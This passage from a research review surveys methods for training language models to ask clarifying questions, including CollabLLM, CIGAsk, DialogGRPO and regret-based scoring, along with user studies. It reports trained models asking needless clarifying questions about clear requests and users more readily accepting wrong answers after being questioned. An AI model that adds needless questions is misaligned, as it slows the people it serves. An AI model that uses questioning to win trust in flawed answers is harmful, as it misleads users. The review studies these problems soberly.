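In one example, the user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one that also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. CollabLLM first asks how the program should work. The reward is based on simulated later turns, so the question gets credit for the correct program that follows.

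In the user study, 201 workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: Llama-3.1-8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM, which was trained from that model. Workers did not know which assistant they were using, and each conversation had to last at least eight turns.

Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM. Participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the model instructed to ask questions. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of participants gave their document a score of 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model.

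The comparison with the instructed model suggests that asking more questions isn't enough. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over", and Wu and colleagues found that its unnecessary questions slowed people down. CollabLLM had a milder version of this problem. One person said it asked for information they had already given.

The study can't separate the effect of better questions from that of shorter replies and better suggestions, because training rewarded all of them. It also couldn't measure when people would give up, since everyone had to complete eight turns.

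In a further test, training a model to ask for clarification also made it ask more often when the question was clear. Wu and colleagues took a version trained only on programming help and gave it questions about short passages from the Abg-CoQA collection. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% without that training, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

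### How people react to clarifying questions

People can be more satisfied with an assistant that asks questions even when its answers are no more reliable. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half the participants received an answer straight away. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, then received an answer that followed those preferences.

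Two-thirds of the answers broke one of the stated requirements. In one case, the user needed the lock installed within a week and chose to install it themselves. The assistant recommended self-installation, but with a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
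| Answers with a mistake accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Feeling understood, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Acceptance rose almost as much for wrong answers as for right ones. People were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than in another part (43%). They may have felt that the part it asked about was already settled.

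Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because without questions the assistant picked preferences at random and more people wanted changes as a matter of taste (19% of answers, compared with 11% after questions). But matching someone's preferences doesn't make a late delivery acceptable. User studies of question-asking need to check outcomes as well as ratings, whereas CollabLLM's main user-study results were ratings and time spent.

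Participants rated the usefulness of these questions at about 8 out of 10, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. However, the researchers had chosen the questions carefully, and each offered two options with their advantages and drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues also cite work on search in which good clarifying questions improved people's results and poor ones hindered them. Together with the complaints about CollabLLM and the instructed model it was compared with, this suggests that people mind repetition more than being asked questions.

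In the picture study, participants typically answered three of a possible 15 questions, and stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough.

Their simulated impatient user didn't behave this way. Before each conversation, the program drew at random the number of questions the user would tolerate, p, with

$$\Pr(p\le b)=\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

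where B is the maximum number of questions. A good question and a useless one therefore used up the same amount of patience. Training with this user brought no clear benefit, even when the test users were impatient in the same way. The model recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% after training with a patient user. A more realistic simulator would make the user's patience depend on whether the questions were useful.

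### How people differ from a game's answerer

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that real users were harder to help than simulated ones on τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an assistant talks to a user and operates software for them. The same GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4 to 84.4% of the time when leading language models played the users.

Qian and colleagues report the opposite, but their tasks were different and they had only five participants. Phan and colleagues identified 13 habits in real conversations that make users harder to help, including keeping their criteria to themselves, gradually changing what they ask for and not cooperating with clarification. They then trained a user simulator to reproduce these habits. When tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users, assistants trained with this simulator did better than assistants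 trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

Three differences matter especially for a model trained on guessing games. First, people may not know the answer. Few drivers can say whether an engine mount is worn, so the model needs to ask about something they can observe.

People also change their minds. Suppose someone asks for a laptop under €800, sees the options and decides to spend €950. A guesser that rules out whatever conflicts with an earlier answer would never suggest a €950 laptop. In a game, an answerer who changes an answer has made a mistake, but this user changed the budget after seeing what €800 buys.

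Finally, a person may be happy with several outcomes. If five of 20 restaurants would suit them, identifying a single restaurant takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Narrowing the list to those five takes only log₂(20/5), or 2 bits. A model that has learned to find a single target could ask about twice as many questions as it needs to.

*One More Turn, Less Regret*, a benchmark described below, includes simulated users who give vague or contradictory replies. With contradictory users, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed 2.3 turns, up from 1.1, and found the right meaning 67.1% of the time, down from 71.1%. Llama 4 Maverick also needed more turns, but its success rate barely changed.

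### CIGAsk's two rewards

Developers can also train a model directly on ambiguous requests. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* does this with a method called CIGAsk, which rewards useful questions separately from the decision to ask. The reward for a question depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{CIG}_t=\ln P(y^*\mid h_t)-\ln P(y^*\mid h_t\text{ without the reply})$$

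Here y* is the correct answer and h_t is the conversation up to and including the reply. Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. If the reply to "Which period are you asking about?" raises the probability of the right figure from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is ln 3, or 1.10. The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3, so this question scores 0.33. "Could you provide more context?" scores almost nothing if the user just repeats the request.

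This resembles the belief reward used by Auzina and colleagues, but the probabilities come from a fixed copy of the model rather than the one being trained. When the researchers used the model being trained instead, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and it asked for clarification on 23.3% of ambiguous questions instead of 87.3%. Using a fixed copy can therefore matter a great deal, which the test by Auzina and colleagues had left unclear.

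The reward for the decision to ask depends on a label in the data that marks each request as ambiguous or clear:

| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of its final answer match those of the correct answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, the collection of questions about financial reports that Su and Healey used. PACIFIC has 15,087 training questions, and about 16% of the whole collection is ambiguous. GPT-4o simulated the user and was given the intended meaning of each question.

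| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Imitation | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the question reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus for asking | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

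Imitation training improved the model's answers but didn't get it to ask questions, even though the example conversations included clarification. The model asked mainly because of the bonus, and the question reward improved the answers that followed. The model scored 0.768 after asking, while Su and Healey's models mostly answered wrongly after they asked. The two measures differ, but models evidently don't have to fail after clarification.

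Because most questions in PACIFIC are clear, a 26% rate of asking about clear questions produces many needless requests for clarification. With 160 ambiguous and 840 clear questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the ambiguous ones and 218 of the clear ones, so about 61% of its requests would be needless. The question reward may contribute to this, since it doesn't depend on whether the request was ambiguous. The same method worked better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones, though its answer score was slightly lower, at 0.774.

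The trained Qwen model asked for clarification less often on ordinary trivia and search questions (5.6% and 9.4% of them, respectively), and it answered them about as well as before training.

The results also depend on a user who answers properly. With a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the user, the trained model asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. That simulated user's reply matched the intended meaning in only one of eight cases checked. The researchers did not test CIGAsk with people.

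### Looking ahead with real requests

CIGAsk needs data in which someone has marked the ambiguous questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* instead takes complete requests and removes information from them. The researchers started with more than 100,000 messages to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that contained everything needed for an answer. On average, each had 1.4 goals and 4.6 details.

Each message has two vaguer versions. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" when only the goal is unclear, and "Help me work on this article" in the vaguest version. A simulated user knows the original message and reveals a missing detail only if the model asks about it.

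The training method, DialogGRPO, prepares the conversations in advance. At each point, a stronger model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers them. If two conversations have uncovered the same facts, the program treats them as the same position. The result is a map of possible conversations, in which a complete one scores

$$R(\tau)=F_1-\lambda L$$

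F₁ measures how well the final answer covers what the user wanted without adding unsupported assumptions. L is the number of questions and λ is the penalty for each. The program then scores an individual question by sampling K ways the conversation could continue:

$$R(q)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\tau_k)+\alpha\min(n,\delta)$$

Here n is the number of facts the question uncovers, δ caps how many count, and α sets their weight. For the vague request about the article, "What should I do with it?" and "How long should the result be?" might each uncover one fact. If conversations that continue from the first question average 0.8 and those from the second average 0.6, the first scores 0.2 higher. Training favours the questions that score best at each position and doesn't require simulating new conversations.

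The researchers applied this to Qwen3.5-27B and tested it on 250 requests, each in all three versions. Coverage is F₁ for the final answer:

| Method | Asks, vaguest version | Asks, complete version | Coverage, vaguest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Prompt to ask | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 62.4% | 56.4% | 0.49 |
| Imitation of the best conversations | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
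| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

When only the goal was unclear, DialogGRPO asked a clarifying question 88.4% of the time. The leading commercial models in the test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so for fewer than 11% of the vague requests.

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement, as it did in the shopping game. It also kept the model from asking about complete requests, so this behavior doesn't depend on DialogGRPO's comparison of questions. Looking ahead still helped, since coverage on the vaguest requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60 without it. Removing the reward for immediate facts hardly changed coverage, but the model uncovered fewer facts per question.

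The model may partly have learned to recognise how the researchers made requests vague. The vaguest versions are usually only 5 to 10 tokens long, and people seldom write "Work on this article, five bullet points". On AmbigQA, a separate dataset that includes questions with several valid answers, the trained model asked for clarification on only 16.3% of those questions, up from 1.1% before training but far below its rate on requests similar to its training requests.

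The paper says its gains are probably an upper limit, because the simulated user always cooperates and its preferences never change.

### Measuring the cost of a whole conversation

High success can hide a tiresome conversation. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, therefore give each conversation a single score:

$$R=U-C-P$$

U is 1 if the model identifies what the user meant and 0 otherwise. C is a penalty for the amount of text the model produces. P contains penalties for unhelpful questions, questions asked after the meaning is clear, failing to answer within the limit of five questioning turns, and some unhelpful replies by the user.

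Regret is the score of a reference program minus the score of the model. The program plans its questions using the benchmark's list of possible meanings and of the questions that separate them. Because some requests benefit more from clarification than others, the team also divides regret by the most that asking could add:

$$\text{normalised regret}=\frac{R_{\text{reference}}-R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{reference}}-R_{\text{immediate}}}$$

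R_immediate is the score of the best immediate answer. If the reference program scores 0.95, the best immediate answer 0.45 and the model 0.65, the normalised regret is 0.6. A value of 0 means the model matched the reference program, and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately.

Ta and colleagues tested existing models on ambiguous questions, with a cooperative simulated user:

| Model | Finds the right meaning | Average turns | Score | Normalised regret |
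|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were right equally often, but Llama's longer conversations cancelled nearly all the benefit of asking. Even the best model missed more than half of the possible benefit. K2-Think's extreme score comes mostly from the penalty for text. If that text includes reasoning that users don't see, the score overstates how tiresome they would find the conversation.

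Product search was harder. Three models tried to identify the product a user wanted among several that matched the request, and their normalised regrets were 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01. Under this scoring, none of them gained anything worthwhile from asking. The ranking could change if the scoring penalised wrong purchases more or words less. The researchers have not yet checked their simulated users against people.

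### Games compared with direct training

No study appears to have compared training the same model on guessing games with training it on ambiguous requests, using equal computation. The closest evidence comes from the DialogGRPO experiment, where Uncertainty of Thoughts, the look-ahead method tested on twenty questions, asked clarifying questions about more than half of the requests that were already complete. Asking that often suits a guessing game, but most people with a complete request would find it annoying.

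Games have practical advantages. A program can produce unlimited new targets, the right answer is always known, and nobody has to decide whether a request is ambiguous. In games such as Mastermind, the program can also calculate exactly how much each question narrowed the possible answers. CIGAsk, by contrast, learns what its annotators consider ambiguous, and DialogGRPO relies on language models to identify the facts in each request.

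The saving may be smaller than it seems, though. The picture assistant learned from 290 descriptions, and Wu and colleagues built CollabLLM's three tasks from 100 articles, 600 programming problems and 200 mathematics problems. Both kinds of training also need something to answer the questions, and a language model used for this costs about the same to run whether it plays a shopper or the answerer in a guessing game.

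Direct training is closer to what users need because it gives the model practice with the kinds of detail people actually leave out. It can also include complete requests, so the model can learn when not to ask, although games can do this too, as the shopping game did by including clear requests. Hiding facts from a complete request creates a guessing game with a known answer that a program or judge can check, so developers can get many of the advantages of a game without using artificial targets.

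Studies with people also favour direct training, mainly because hardly any have tested training on games. The CollabLLM and picture studies had 277 participants in total. Models trained on twenty questions have improved at simulated customer service and personalisation, but language models played the users in those tests.

A fair comparison would train three copies of one model, one on games, one on incomplete requests and one on a mixture of the two, with the same number of conversations and the same simulated user. People would then bring their own requests, some clear and some unclear. Researchers would need to record whether each person got what they wanted, how many questions were needless, how often people gave up, and how many of the model's mistakes they accepted. The mixture is worth testing because games might still be useful as early practice for a model that later trains on real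 requests.
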